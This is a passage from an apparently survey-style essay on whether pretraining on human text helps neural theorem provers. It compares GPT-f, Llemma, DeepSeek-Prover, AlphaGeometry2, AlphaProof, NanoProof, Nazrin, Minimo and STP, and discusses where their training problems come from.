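Translation is also a narrow task. A translation model has to preserve the meaning of a passage in another language, while a model like GPT-f predicts the next token across all kinds of web pages, including arguments, instructions and calculations. The comparison isolates the effect of language more strictly than the GPT-f experiment does, but it tests only translation, with the words' representations removed. It refutes the claim that every kind of training on human language helps a prover, but it provides little evidence against the claim that broad pretraining helps.

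The puzzle results are stronger evidence that some useful preparation for formal reasoning has nothing to do with words. The gains also appeared outside Isabelle. In Lean, the share of correct first guesses at the next lemma rose from 15.8% to 29.8% when the model had never seen that lemma in training. The puzzles helped older LSTM networks much less than they helped transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's attention mechanism, which can learn from data which symbols to connect. A model that has practised matching patterns, keeping track of what each symbol stands for and copying the right string into place has less to learn from its first formal proofs. Ordinary text could teach some of the same habits, since a reader of English has to keep track of who "she" is and a reader of code has to follow each variable. Part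 of GPT-f's gain from CommonCrawl may have come from this.

Probably not all of it did. On Metamath, the language GPT-f works in, where every proof step is a substitution, the mixture of puzzles raised the share of correct first guesses only from 67.7% to 69.1%. The models may already have learned substitution well enough from the 1.4 million real Metamath steps they had.

This is hard to compare with GPT-f's 11 points because LIME's tests count single predictions, not finished proofs. If a proof needed ten correct steps in a row and each was an independent guess, the change from 67.7% to 69.1% would raise the chance of completing it from 2.0% to 2.5%, an increase of almost a quarter. But a prover that can search doesn't need its first guess to be right, and LIME's scoring also rejects a valid intermediate claim if it differs from the one in the original proof. A better test would pretrain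 a GPT-f-style model on the puzzles instead of CommonCrawl and count the theorems it proves.

More recent work transfers in the opposite direction. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a model of 254 million parameters on formal derivations and then on English. A program generated the derivations from 247 rules of inference by starting from a goal and working backwards to premises that would imply it. It then made copies of the derivations with the symbols renamed. After training the model on about 2.5 billion tokens of derivations, Cheng and colleagues discarded the embeddings, as Wu and colleagues had done, and trained it on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

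The model then learned some language skills faster. Across 17 simple tasks, such as forming words and answering questions about a short passage, it finished with an average of 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for a model that had seen only English. It also reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English. The benefit depended on the type of symbolic data. Training first on sorting and set operations gave 76.8%, no better than English alone, while training on nested brackets and similar patterns gave 80.3%.

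These figures need some caution, since each came from a single full-length run. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%, which could favour such models over the English-only baseline. The advantage nearly disappears on more general measures. Perplexity on English text improved by about 1%, and all the models levelled off at roughly the same score on a standard grammar test.

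They did not test theorem proving, so the results don't show whether a prover should learn logic before English. The results do make one explanation of the GPT-f result more plausible. If training on derivations helps a network learn English, the two probably share some structure, and training on English may help a network learn derivations. A prover could then benefit from a web page about cooking without using any facts about food. This is still a conjecture. To test it, someone would have to follow each kind of pretraining with training on formal proofs and count the theorems proved.

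### Mathematical text, code and formal proofs in one mixture

After GPT-f, researchers usually took an existing language model and continued pretraining it on mathematics, because there is little formal text to train on. Azerbayev and colleagues point out that one large collection of computer code contains over 700 gigabytes of Python but only 322 megabytes of Lean.

Llemma started from Code Llama, which is the general language model Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code. It was then trained further on Proof-Pile-2, which contains 55 billion tokens of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. The 7-billion-parameter version trained for 200 billion tokens, which took it through much of this material several times.

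Llemma is Code Llama with extra training. On the Lean version of miniF2F, Code Llama proved 20.49% of the test problems at 7 billion parameters, and Llemma proved 26.23%. At 34 billion parameters, the scores were 22.13% and 25.82%. Both models were prompted with three examples of proof steps and had no fine-tuning for the task. In Isabelle, where the models also received a human-written informal proof, the extra training raised the smaller model's score from 17.62% to 22.13% and the larger one's from 18.03% to 21.31%. The test set has 244 problems, so each gain is 8 to 14 problems. The larger Llemma trained on a quarter as many tokens as the smaller one, which may be why it did no better.

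This compares a model trained on a lot of text and code with one trained on still more text and code, plus formal proofs. Proof-Pile-2 includes over 1.5 billion tokens of formal mathematics, among them proof states from Lean and Isabelle, and proof states are what the model has to read in the Lean test. The whole improvement could in principle have come from the formal mathematics, which is a small fraction of the collection. Azerbayev and colleagues tried several mixtures of papers, web pages and code, but they judged them by how well a model predicted school mathematics problems written in ordinary language, and they left a full investigation of formal mathematics for others. Llemma therefore shows that specialized pretraining helps a prover, but not how much of the help comes from natural-language text.

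The Llemma paper also examined whether a pretrained model's good score might reflect solutions memorized from the web. It searched Proof-Pile-2 for long word-for-word overlaps with MATH, a set of competition problems that is also one of the sources of miniF2F. The search found overlaps for about 7% of the test problems but only 0.6% of the reference solutions. In a sample of 100 matching pages, 49 gave a different solution with the same answer and 41 gave no solution. Llemma's accuracy showed no clear relationship with these overlaps. On the hardest problems, it answered 6.08% correctly with an overlap and 6.39% without one. These results are mildly reassuring, but the search would miss a reworded problem, and the accuracy figures are for informal answers. A proof idea learned from an overlapping page could still help with a formal proof.

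*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) started from a base model trained on even more mathematics. This model, DeepSeekMath-Base, has 7 billion parameters and had trained on 120 billion tokens related to mathematics. Before any fine-tuning on formal proofs, it solved 27.5% of the miniF2F test problems within 128 attempts. GPT-4, a far larger general-purpose model, solved 23.0% within 64. The extra attempts probably account for part of that gap, but the result suggests that broad knowledge does not make up for having less mathematical training.

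Fine-tuning on proofs from Mathlib raised the base model's score to 31.2%, and fine-tuning on proofs of autoformalized problems raised it to 42.6%. Before fine-tuning, the base model already solved about two-thirds as many problems as the version that scored 42.6%. This fraction doesn't show how much pretraining contributed, which depends on how well a model with random weights would do after the same fine-tuning. The ablations in *DeepSeek-Prover* never vary the base model, only the source, quality and quantity of the formal proofs and the number of rounds of practice.

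GPT-f left open whether the gap between models with and without pretraining closes as formal data accumulates, and the experiment on data quantity comes close to answering this. The fine-tuned model solved 24.18% of the test problems with 1,000 synthetic proofs, 37.7% with 100,000, and 40.16% with about 8 million. Repeating the experiment on a model without pretraining would show directly whether the gap closes. This would take fairly little computation, since there is no pretraining to run and the fine-tuning proofs already exist. But the new model would still depend indirectly on natural language, because a pretrained model translated the problems and found the proofs.

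In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining DeepSeekMath-Base on mathematics and code, focusing on Lean, Isabelle and Metamath. The resulting base model solved 29.7% of miniF2F within 128 attempts, about two points more than DeepSeekMath-Base had solved in the earlier paper. The two papers used different test set-ups, so the difference could easily be an artefact. The added material also mixes prose, code and formal proofs again.

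After fine-tuning, the V1.5 model solved about 50% within 128 attempts, and the score hardly depended on whether it wrote out its reasoning in words. Even with 6,400 attempts, the base model solved only 42.2%, while the fine-tuned model solved 48.2% with 32. The base model had been pretrained on a large amount of mathematical text, but it performed far worse than it did after fine-tuning on a comparatively modest 9 billion tokens of formal proofs. We would expect this result on the head-start view, but it is also compatible with the informal-first view, because Xin and colleagues had filled the fine-tuning data with explanations in ordinary language.

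For a prover that has to work across a whole library of mathematics, the most informative measurement is still GPT-f's 11-point gain from pretraining at 700 million parameters. Google DeepMind compared pretrained and from-scratch models for AlphaGeometry2 in 2025, but only in plane geometry. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof, from 2026, has no otherwise identical pretrained version to compare it with, and its own base training included mathematical prose.

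## Provers trained with little or no ordinary language

Google DeepMind's comparison of pretrained and from-scratch models covers only plane geometry, but it had a practically unlimited supply of formal proofs, which the GPT-f experiment lacked. If the benefit of human text shrinks as formal data accumulates, it should shrink first in plane geometry. The evidence from the rest of mathematics is harder to interpret, because the strongest provers there have all trained on a great deal of text, and the ones that haven't are tiny.

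### How AlphaGeometry works

Many geometry proofs depend on a point that the problem doesn't mention. To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, a textbook proof may add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C match. Thinking of D is the creative step, and the rest follows by rule.

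AlphaGeometry (Trinh et al., 2024) divides the work in the same way. A symbolic engine starts from the given facts and applies a fixed list of deduction rules until nothing new follows. If the goal is among the results, the proof is complete. Otherwise a neural network proposes an extra point, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram. Because the engine makes every deduction, a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

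The engine also supplies the training data. A program draws a random diagram, and the engine deduces every fact it can. For each fact, the program traces back through the deductions to find the points and premises that the proof used. Some of those points, like D in the example, are not needed to state the fact, and the network learns to suggest such points. The original network therefore learned from no human text, proofs or problems, although people wrote the engine's rules and designed the language. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe a successor trained on about 300 million such theorems, compared with 100 million for the original. They deliberately avoided using human problems as starting diagrams.

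In AlphaGeometry2, the engine also gives the network hints: the facts derived so far, the further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and those that hold numerically in the diagram. A person working backwards from the goal might make similar notes in words.

Chervonyi and colleagues tested the system on every geometry problem from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024, which they count as 50 formal problems. They also report scores on an older set of 30 problems that the original AlphaGeometry could express.

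| System | Solved of 50 | Solved of 30 | Did its models train on human text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry2's engine alone | 16 | 15 | It has no learned model |
| Wu's method with the original engine | Not reported | 21 | It has no learned model |
| AlphaGeometry | 27 | 25 | No |
| AlphaGeometry2, original training set-up | 38 | 28 | Apparently not |
| AlphaGeometry2, full system | 42 | 30 | Some of them did |

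The average gold medallist would solve 40.9 of the 50. The full system solves 42, but it isn't a language-free prover, because some of its networks began as models pretrained on mathematical text. The 38 is more relevant here. Chervonyi and colleagues use "AG1 setup" for training from scratch in the geometry language, so this row probably shows what AlphaGeometry2 can do without human text. Pretraining on text could have helped the full system solve the other four problems, but so could the improved search or the variety of models.

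### Text makes little difference in geometry

Before fine-tuning a pretrained model on their data, Chervonyi and colleagues tested whether an ordinary model's vocabulary and language would hurt performance. A model using a custom vocabulary of a few thousand whole words, such as `coll` for "collinear", solved as many olympiad problems as one using a general-purpose vocabulary of 300,000 word fragments. They then translated the entire training set into English, so that `coll a d g` became "a d g are collinear", and trained a new model of the same size, which did equally well.

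This tested notation more than language, because the English version contains the same facts in the same order as the formal one and doesn't explain why someone would add a particular point. The result shows that a network can work in either notation, but not whether it would benefit from a person's explanation of how to find the proof.

The pretraining test is more relevant to the dispute. Chervonyi and colleagues took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, pretrained on public mathematical datasets, and fine-tuned it on the geometry data. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on the geometry data from scratch. The pretrained model started with a lower loss, meaning it predicted the next token better, but both models reached the same loss after 200 billion tokens and solved about the same number of the 50 problems.

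GPT-f trained on only about a billion tokens of formal proofs, and pretraining raised its score by 11 points. In geometry, with 200 times as much formal training, the advantage disappeared, as the head-start view predicts. This is hard to explain on the informal-first view, because suggesting a helpful point looks very much like having a new idea.

The solve rates are weaker evidence than they look, though. Smaller models did as well as the 3.3-billion-parameter ones, and so did larger models that Chervonyi and colleagues trained in a different way. If even changing the model's size doesn't affect the score, the score may not reflect any effect of pretraining either. The engine and the search may be limiting the system instead. The loss is a more sensitive measure, since larger models reached a lower loss in other runs, so the convergence of the two loss curves is more convincing than the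 solve rates. But the loss covers the whole proof, while the system uses only the points that the network suggests.

The pretrained models and those trained from scratch suggested slightly different points, and the search solved more problems when it used both. This may reflect a small lasting contribution from human text, but two from-scratch models with different random starts might also complement each other, and Chervonyi and colleagues report no test of this.

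The points AlphaGeometry2 adds don't look like imitations of those in human proofs. Problem G7 from the 2009 olympiad shortlist concerns a triangle ABC whose incentre, the centre of its inscribed circle, splits it into three smaller triangles. The task is to prove that ABC is equilateral if the incentres of those three triangles form an equilateral triangle. The only solutions Chervonyi and colleagues knew of used calculation or proof by contradiction. AlphaGeometry2 added 13 points, most of them centres of circles through other points, and then completed the proof using only equal angles and ratios. Chervonyi and colleagues remark that most people would not construct these points. That fits Silver and Sutton's claim that a system can find strategies that imitation would miss, though one of the pretrained models may have suggested some of the 13.

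### Why geometry is a favourable case

The engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems. When combined with Wu's method, a purely algebraic technique that turns a diagram into polynomial equations, the original engine solves 21 of the older 30. This combination involves no learning, yet it does better than the average bronze medallist, who would solve 19.3.

The system can therefore succeed even when most of the network's suggestions are wrong. Twenty-six of the problems need an extra construction. The system solves two of them using only the network's most likely suggestion, and nine using 32 varied suggestions with no further search. The remaining gains come from a search that tries thousands of combinations, which is practical because the engine is fast. On a test set of 25 olympiad problems, the new engine finishes in 3.4 seconds, while the old one took nearly 20 minutes.

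The language is also very small. The original AlphaGeometry had nine kinds of statement, such as "these three points lie on a line" and "these two lengths are equal". A network can quickly become useful in such a language. One of the AlphaGeometry2 models, together with the engine, solved 27 of the 50 problems after training on only 200 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the eventual total.

This convenience requires extra work from the people who design the system. The nine kinds of statement covered 66% of the olympiad geometry problems, and Chervonyi and colleagues had to extend the language by hand to reach 88%. The extended language still can't express inequalities, three-dimensional figures, or problems about an arbitrary number of points. Two of the problems that the system attempted but failed to solve involve techniques such as inversion, which the engine doesn't include. The network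 can't add techniques, because it can only suggest points. In theory enough extra points could make up for the missing techniques, but the proofs would be longer and the search slower.

Most of mathematics has none of these advantages. No engine can start from a random point in ring theory, for example, and generate millions of theorems that resemble the ones mathematicians care about. The geometry results are good evidence for the symbolic view in the kind of field where it was already most plausible.

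### AlphaProof and the missing ablation

AlphaProof comes closest to extending the same plan to the rest of competition mathematics. It searches for proofs without writing explanations, learns mostly from its own proofs, and scores far higher than any earlier prover of its kind. Hubert and colleagues describe its pretraining in detail but report no run without it, which would be the most valuable single experiment on this subject.

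Hubert and colleagues' network has 3 billion parameters. An encoder processes the proof state exactly as Lean displays it, and a decoder proposes six possible next tactics at a time. They pretrained the network on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going over the data about 50 times. They removed all Lean code from this text to keep out formal proofs of the test problems. They then trained the network on human proofs from Mathlib, which contained only about 5 million tokens of tactics, and this stage took 10 TPU-days. So when reinforcement learning began, almost everything the network had learned came from prose and from code in languages other than Lean.

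AlphaProof's pretraining on text probably needed no more than a tenth as much computation as its main reinforcement learning, which took 80,000 TPU-days. Kripner and Straka estimate that training a base model takes six operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, a network of 3 billion parameters that processes 12 trillion tokens, as AlphaProof's encoder did, needs about 2 × 10²³ operations. This is roughly 2,700 TPU-days at the chip's full speed and perhaps two or three times that in practice.

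Pretraining on text can be indispensable even if it takes little compute. AlphaProof trains only on its successful attempts, so a network that never completes a proof learns nothing from practice. Chess programs don't have this problem, because every game ends in a result they can learn from. In Lean, a tactic can be any string of text, but nearly all strings are invalid, so an untrained network would find valid ones only by luck. This may be what Hubert and colleagues mean when they call pretraining a foundation for learning from small formal datasets. If so, text mainly helps a prover get started, and a simpler set of tactics or a larger collection of formal proofs could replace it.

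Practice clearly improved the network. The final network solves about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search per problem, while versions from earlier in training could not reach that level even with vastly more search.

AlphaProof's proof of a problem from the 2020 olympiad gives an idea of what it learned. The problem is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. The proof, printed in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, has two steps. The first uses the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second uses `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for a combination of known inequalities that implies the goal, with some cubes as hints, including those of a − b and 1 − a.

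The whole proof depends on the idea in its first step, which a person could describe in a sentence. AlphaProof produced that step without writing any such sentence. This counts against the claim that a prover has to plan in words, but AlphaProof may still have learned the idea from text, since Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data might have included informal solutions to past olympiad problems. Other proofs in the supplement look much less human. In several, AlphaProof labels a variable `and`, and some lines are so dense that a reader would struggle to explain their purpose.

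AlphaProof also depends on a general language model during its longest runs. For the hardest problems, it practises on hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem. A Gemini model writes many of these after seeing some of 791 example pairs. Its instructions draw on common human advice, such as simplifying the problem, generalizing it, proposing a lemma or looking for an analogy. A conventional program adds variants by altering the hypotheses or the goal. On 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with twelve TPU-hours of search per problem and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of this extra practice. The gain of nearly 15 points therefore reflects both more practice and the use of variants written by a model trained on human text.

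The results also vary widely by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. More search hardly helped in combinatorics. When Hubert and colleagues increased the budget from two TPU-minutes to twelve TPU-hours, the score rose from 38.6% to 61.3% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 13.5% in combinatorics. Both of the 2024 olympiad problems that AlphaProof attempted and failed to solve were in combinatorics.

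AlphaProof may have struggled with combinatorics because it had worse problems to practise on. Hubert and colleagues' translation system produced a correct formal version of 81.3% of a sample of olympiad problems in algebra, but only 33.3% in combinatorics. One of the two unsolved problems was also so hard to state in Lean that experts failed to do it within the first day. Such difficulty slows down any formal prover, with or without language. A supporter of the informal-first view could still argue that thinking in words would help most in combinatorics, because proofs there most need ideas that no standard tactic supplies. That is a reasonable guess, but these results don't require it.

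### What NanoProof's lower score means

Kripner and Straka modeled NanoProof, a prover with 1 billion parameters, on AlphaProof but used a small fraction of the resources. Supervised training, which included 10 billion tokens of mathematical web text and 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, took about 16 hours on four GPUs. Reinforcement learning took another 45 hours. They also tried adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub between the web text and the proof steps, but left it out because they saw no improvement.

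NanoProof solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts. Kripner and Straka cite 88.1% within 32 attempts for Goedel-Prover-V2, which started from a large pretrained language model and reasons in words before it writes a proof. The 37-point difference does not measure the value of language.

Differences in scale between two provers of the same design can produce a larger gap than the one between NanoProof and Goedel-Prover-V2. AlphaProof solves 96.3% of the same corrected test set with two TPU-minutes per problem, 45 points more than NanoProof, though neither prover writes explanations or started from an existing general-purpose model. The search budget can't account for the difference either, because NanoProof's 16 attempts use about twice as much computation per problem as AlphaProof's two minutes, by Kripner and Straka's rough conversion. AlphaProof has three times as many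 parameters, processed far more text in training, and had about 25,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning.

Comparing other provers gives a rough idea of how much size and training method matter. BFS-Prover and its successor BFS-Prover-V2 also work one tactic at a time, but they began as pretrained language models. BFS-Prover solves 72.95% of miniF2F, and BFS-Prover-V2 solves 82.4% with 7 billion parameters, so better training added more than nine points at a similar size. With 32 billion parameters, BFS-Prover-V2 solves 86.1%. These figures come from different protocols, but size and method each seem to add several points among provers that all had broad pretraining. Goedel-Prover-V2 differs from NanoProof in both size and method.

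The attempt counts aren't comparable either. In each attempt, Goedel-Prover-V2 writes one complete proof along with its reasoning, while NanoProof runs a 512-step search that can try several tactics in Lean at each step.

NanoProof, a small model trained on little text, often finds proofs with unnecessary steps. During training, it proved that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) in 30 tactics, most of which rearrange terms and then rearrange them back. One tactic cites identities for sines and cosines, which have nothing to do with the problem. A separate program then deleted every tactic the proof didn't need, leaving three. In one typical run, the same program shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. A model with a plan would presumably have written the three tactics directly, but a prover can do without a plan if something else removes the unnecessary tactics afterwards.

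Kripner and Straka released their code, data and weights, so another group could run the same pipeline three times: once from a general pretrained model with a billion parameters, once with the mathematical web text, and once from random weights with only the proof steps. Researchers would learn more about the role of language from the differences between those runs than from any of the comparisons with published systems.

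### Provers with no text at all

The GPT-f models that weren't pretrained were trained without ordinary-language text, and the larger one still proved 31.58% of its test theorems. So a network can learn to prove theorems from formal proofs alone. Some of the most widely used theorem-proving tools don't need a neural network.

A hammer is a program that tries to finish the current goal in a proof assistant automatically. The best known is Sledgehammer, the hammer for Isabelle. It selects facts from the library that look relevant, translates them and the goal into a simpler logic, and passes everything to automatic provers such as E. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer rebuilds it in a form that Isabelle will check. *Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that hammers depend mostly on conventional automated reasoning. They don't use English. People use them for the routine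 steps of a longer proof. Hammers usually do badly when a goal needs induction or an object that nobody has yet defined, so a person or a language model typically handles those steps. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* relies on this division of labour.

Nazrin is an attempt to learn a hammer's job from data, still without text. Lean tactics can take an unlimited variety of forms, which is why pretraining is so useful to AlphaProof. The standard tactic `use`, for example, accepts an expression of any length. Nazrin instead chooses from a short list of what Aniva and colleagues call atomic tactics, each with a finite number of options, so its network doesn't have to learn to write expressions. Its `apply` tactic, for instance, takes exactly one known fact. The list includes a counterpart for every basic way of building a proof in Lean, so in principle a sequence of atomic tactics can prove anything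 that Lean can.

Nazrin chooses proof steps from a finite menu, but it can still supply a new object, such as the number in a proof that a suitable number exists, by leaving it blank at first. Suppose the goal is to find a whole number x with x ≥ 2. The prover leaves x open and moves on to the inequality. Applying the fact that every number is at least as large as itself then forces x to be 2. Aniva and colleagues give a more realistic example from analysis. A textbook proof about limits often begins with a strange choice of δ that only makes sense several lines later. Someone looking for the proof would leave δ open, work out what the inequalities require, and fill it in at the end. Part of the apparent foresight in a finished proof therefore comes from the order in which people write it down, and a prover doesn't need verbal insight to reproduce it.

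This trick can't supply every value a proof needs. In the 1988 Putnam problem that GPT-4 solved, the decisive step was to set x, y and z to a − 1, b − 1 and 1. No standard fact has the right form to supply these three values, so a prover has to invent them. Nazrin's network also can't process numbers or strings, which Aniva and colleagues leave to future work.

Nazrin's network takes no words as input either. Aniva and colleagues convert each goal into a graph whose nodes are the parts of an expression and whose edges show how those parts relate. The conversion erases variable names, so ∫ f(x) dx and ∫ f(y) dy give the same graph. The network learns from formal proofs a list of numbers for each definition or theorem in the library, and it computes lists for new ones from their structure. The version for Mathlib has 11 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as NanoProof, and runs on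 an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

To obtain training data, Aniva and colleagues wrote an algorithm that converts existing proofs into atomic tactics. It succeeded on about 58% of 170,180 theorems. They ordered these so that each theorem came after everything it depends on, split the list into slices of about 10,000, trained on one slice and tested on the next. With a limit of 15 seconds per theorem, their prover, Nazrin, proved 57% of a sample from Lean's standard library and 34% of a sample from Mathlib. It proved some theorems that Aesop and Grind, two hand-written automatic tactics, could not.

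The test favored Nazrin in two ways. Aniva and colleagues gave it perfect premise selection, so it received the relevant library facts in advance. Finding those facts among the hundreds of thousands in Mathlib is a large part of the difficulty of a real proof. The theorems also came from the 58% that the algorithm could convert, which are probably simpler than average. Most of them are small steps in a library rather than contest problems, so the 34% isn't comparable to NanoProof's 50.8% or AlphaProof's 96.3%.

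On the other hand, Aniva and colleagues trained Nazrin only on existing human proofs, without reinforcement learning, and didn't tune its design. AlphaProof's strength came largely from far more practice than any text-free prover for general mathematics has had. Choosing from a list of atomic tactics might let a network with no pretraining complete enough early proofs to begin learning from its own successes, the stage where text seems to help AlphaProof most. Testing this would take a system like Nazrin, a large set of practice problems, and far more computing power than an ordinary computer has.

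## Where the training problems come from

To practise on a large scale, a text-free prover like Nazrin needs many theorems to attempt. A Go program doesn't need a supply of problems because every game starts from the same empty board. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) describe this as a difference in rewards, since the rules of Go determine who has won, but mathematicians have to decide for themselves which conjectures are worth their time.

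The statements also have to be the right difficulty, because a prover that trains on its successes gains little from theorems it always proves or never proves. Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that one of their provers solved about 11% of a large problem set, then made 2.5 million attempts at the rest. Only 131 succeeded, too few for further training to have much effect.

### Translating human problems

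*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* was an early attempt to address the shortage of formal practice problems by translation. Earlier researchers had asked people to formalize problems by hand, but this paper used a language model. AlphaProof's developers used the same approach to produce their 80 million practice statements.

Hubert and colleagues describe how they trained their translator, a specialized version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts first formalized about 2,500 problems and, for some 50 of them, explained how they had arrived at the translation. Gemini then wrote similar explanations for the others, which produced about 7,000 training examples. Next, the translator was trained on problems that already had a correct formal version. Because a correct translation could be worded differently from the existing one, AlphaProof tried to prove the two equivalent. The translations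 that passed were added to the training examples, which grew to about 70,000. Szegedy had predicted that reasoning and translation would improve each other, and in this case the prover helped train its own translator.

The finished translator correctly translated 60% of 50 sampled olympiad problems and 64% of 50 sampled Putnam problems. That error rate does little harm in practice problems, though it would be unacceptable in a library. Suppose a translator takes the 1988 Putnam problem about ab = xy + xz + yz + 1 and omits the condition that a and b are at least 2. The new statement is false because, when a = b = 1, three positive products would have to add up to zero. AlphaProof can refute it and learn from the refutation. The developers also generated an average of about 80 formal versions of each problem, which made it more likely that at least one was correct.

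Bad translations do more harm when a prover can't learn from refutations. Dong and Ma trained on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 translated statements, and examined 20 that their prover had failed to prove. Sixteen were accurate translations, yet 13 of the 20 were unprovable. One cause was that the original informal problem left out an assumption, so even a perfect translation would have reproduced the mistake.

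AlphaProof's training prioritizes "interesting" problems, meaning those it has rarely attempted or has solved on some recent attempts but not others. This criterion measures difficulty rather than mathematical value. It can work despite being crude because people had already chosen the million original problems. Hubert and colleagues call mathematical taste an open research question.

NanoProof's autoformalized practice set has a similar origin, although Kripner and Straka note that people formalized a sizable portion of the collection it came from. Their training program uses much the same measure of difficulty and also gives less weight to theorems NanoProof has proved with a single tactic.

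Even if a prover were trained without any text, such a curriculum would still come from human mathematics, translated by a language model. The translation would be easier to replace than the selection of problems, since experts could in principle formalize a million problems by hand. People who set a contest problem have usually checked that it has a proof of reasonable length and judged that the proof needs an idea worth knowing. Hubert and colleagues report no comparison with an equally large set of machine-invented problems, so their results don't show how much this selection contributed.

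### Minimo: learning from axioms alone

Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, uses no text or problems written by humans. Its network starts from random weights and receives only the axioms of one subject: propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, or group theory. It then alternates between writing conjectures and trying to prove them.

An untrained network would normally write gibberish, so a conventional program restricts it to tokens that can continue a well-formed statement. The network can write 2 + 1 = 0, for example, but not 2 + = 1. Most early conjectures are false or too hard, and Minimo proves only 10–20% of them. However, a failed search often proves something else. While trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, Minimo may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Poesia and colleagues relabel that result as if it had been the goal, which gives the network a true statement and a proof to train on.

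Minimo rates the difficulty of each theorem by how unlikely its current network was to produce the proof. The hardest tenth get the label "hard", and the network learns to write conjectures that fit a requested label. Without the relabelling, the conjectures that Minimo could prove became easy and stayed easy.

Minimo trained for five rounds of 200 conjectures each. In group theory, the longest proof it found grew from 4 steps to 9. Poesia and colleagues also tested it on theorems chosen by people, using 35 from a classic logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean. Its success rate rose during training. Only the final version proved that succ(n) + m = succ(n + m), where succ(n) is the number after n. The proof requires induction on the right variable, but it is a beginner's exercise, far easier than an olympiad problem. A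 thousand conjectures is very little practice, so we can't tell from this result what the same method could do with AlphaProof's budget.

The conjectures themselves are a more serious concern. In group theory, Minimo began with statements such as e = e, where e is the identity element. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Both sides equal e under that assumption, so the conjecture still reduces to e = e.

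Poesia and colleagues trace this to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo can't save a theorem as a lemma or introduce a definition, so it usually makes a conjecture harder by making it longer. Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them, so deeper theorems soon become infeasible to prove. Minimo's apparent lack of taste may therefore be partly an inability to build on earlier results, and a system that could store lemmas might drift less even if it had no sense of what is interesting.

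### STP: a trained prover writes its own exercises

STP, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, gets much closer to contest mathematics, but it starts with far more prior training. For their main experiments in Lean, Dong and Ma began with a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that had already trained on mathematical text, code and formal proofs. They fine-tuned this one model to write both proofs and conjectures. Its examples of conjecturing came from Mathlib. Given a lemma and a theorem whose proof uses it, the model had to write a later theorem from the same file that also uses the lemma. During self-play, the model takes a statement it has already proved, usually from LeanWorkbook, and writes a related one.

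Some of the results are sensible exercises. From the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1, STP produced the generalization 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ. Others are odd. From the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, STP produced the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so few people would think of stating this. Dong and Ma suggest that the claim may still help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

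After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. It solved 65.0% of miniF2F, a set of school contest problems, within 3,200 attempts. The starting model had already solved 53.3% before STP invented any problems of its own. Part of the gain came from adding the validation problems of two benchmarks to the training set. Without them, STP solved 61.1%. On PutnamBench, it solved only 8 of the 644 problems then available.

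The invented conjectures helped mainly by giving the prover more successes to learn from. In the Isabelle experiment, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at human problems succeeded, but the prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures. The conjectures had less direct value as training data. When Dong and Ma retrained the final model, adding the proofs of conjectures to those of LeanWorkbook problems raised benchmark scores by two or three points. STP shows that a pretrained prover can extend a human curriculum, but not that a prover could learn without one.

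### Keeping invented problems worthwhile

Szegedy doubted self-play in mathematics because nobody could tell a machine which statements are interesting. One of the oldest attempts at this was Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, from the 1970s. Poesia and colleagues recount that it judged its conjectures by a set of principles and by the evidence it collected. It defined prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, but it didn't try to prove its conjectures.

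Recent systems mostly reward difficulty, which a conjecturer can achieve by making statements needlessly complicated. To guard against this, Dong and Ma discarded the 20% of conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to their statements, since a long statement with a short proof is often padded. They also weighted the remaining conjectures to match the mix of topics among the unproved human problems. This weighting depends on human choices, because the human problems set the target mix. It was also only partly successful, according to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes STP's conjectures as tending to cluster around particular topics even when the starting theorems are varied.

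In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained for much longer and found that the conjecturer eventually produced artificially complex problems that didn't help the prover. In a run that rewarded difficulty without judging quality, over 80% of the invented problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B". Proving one alternative proves the whole statement, so adding more can make a problem look complicated without making it deeper.

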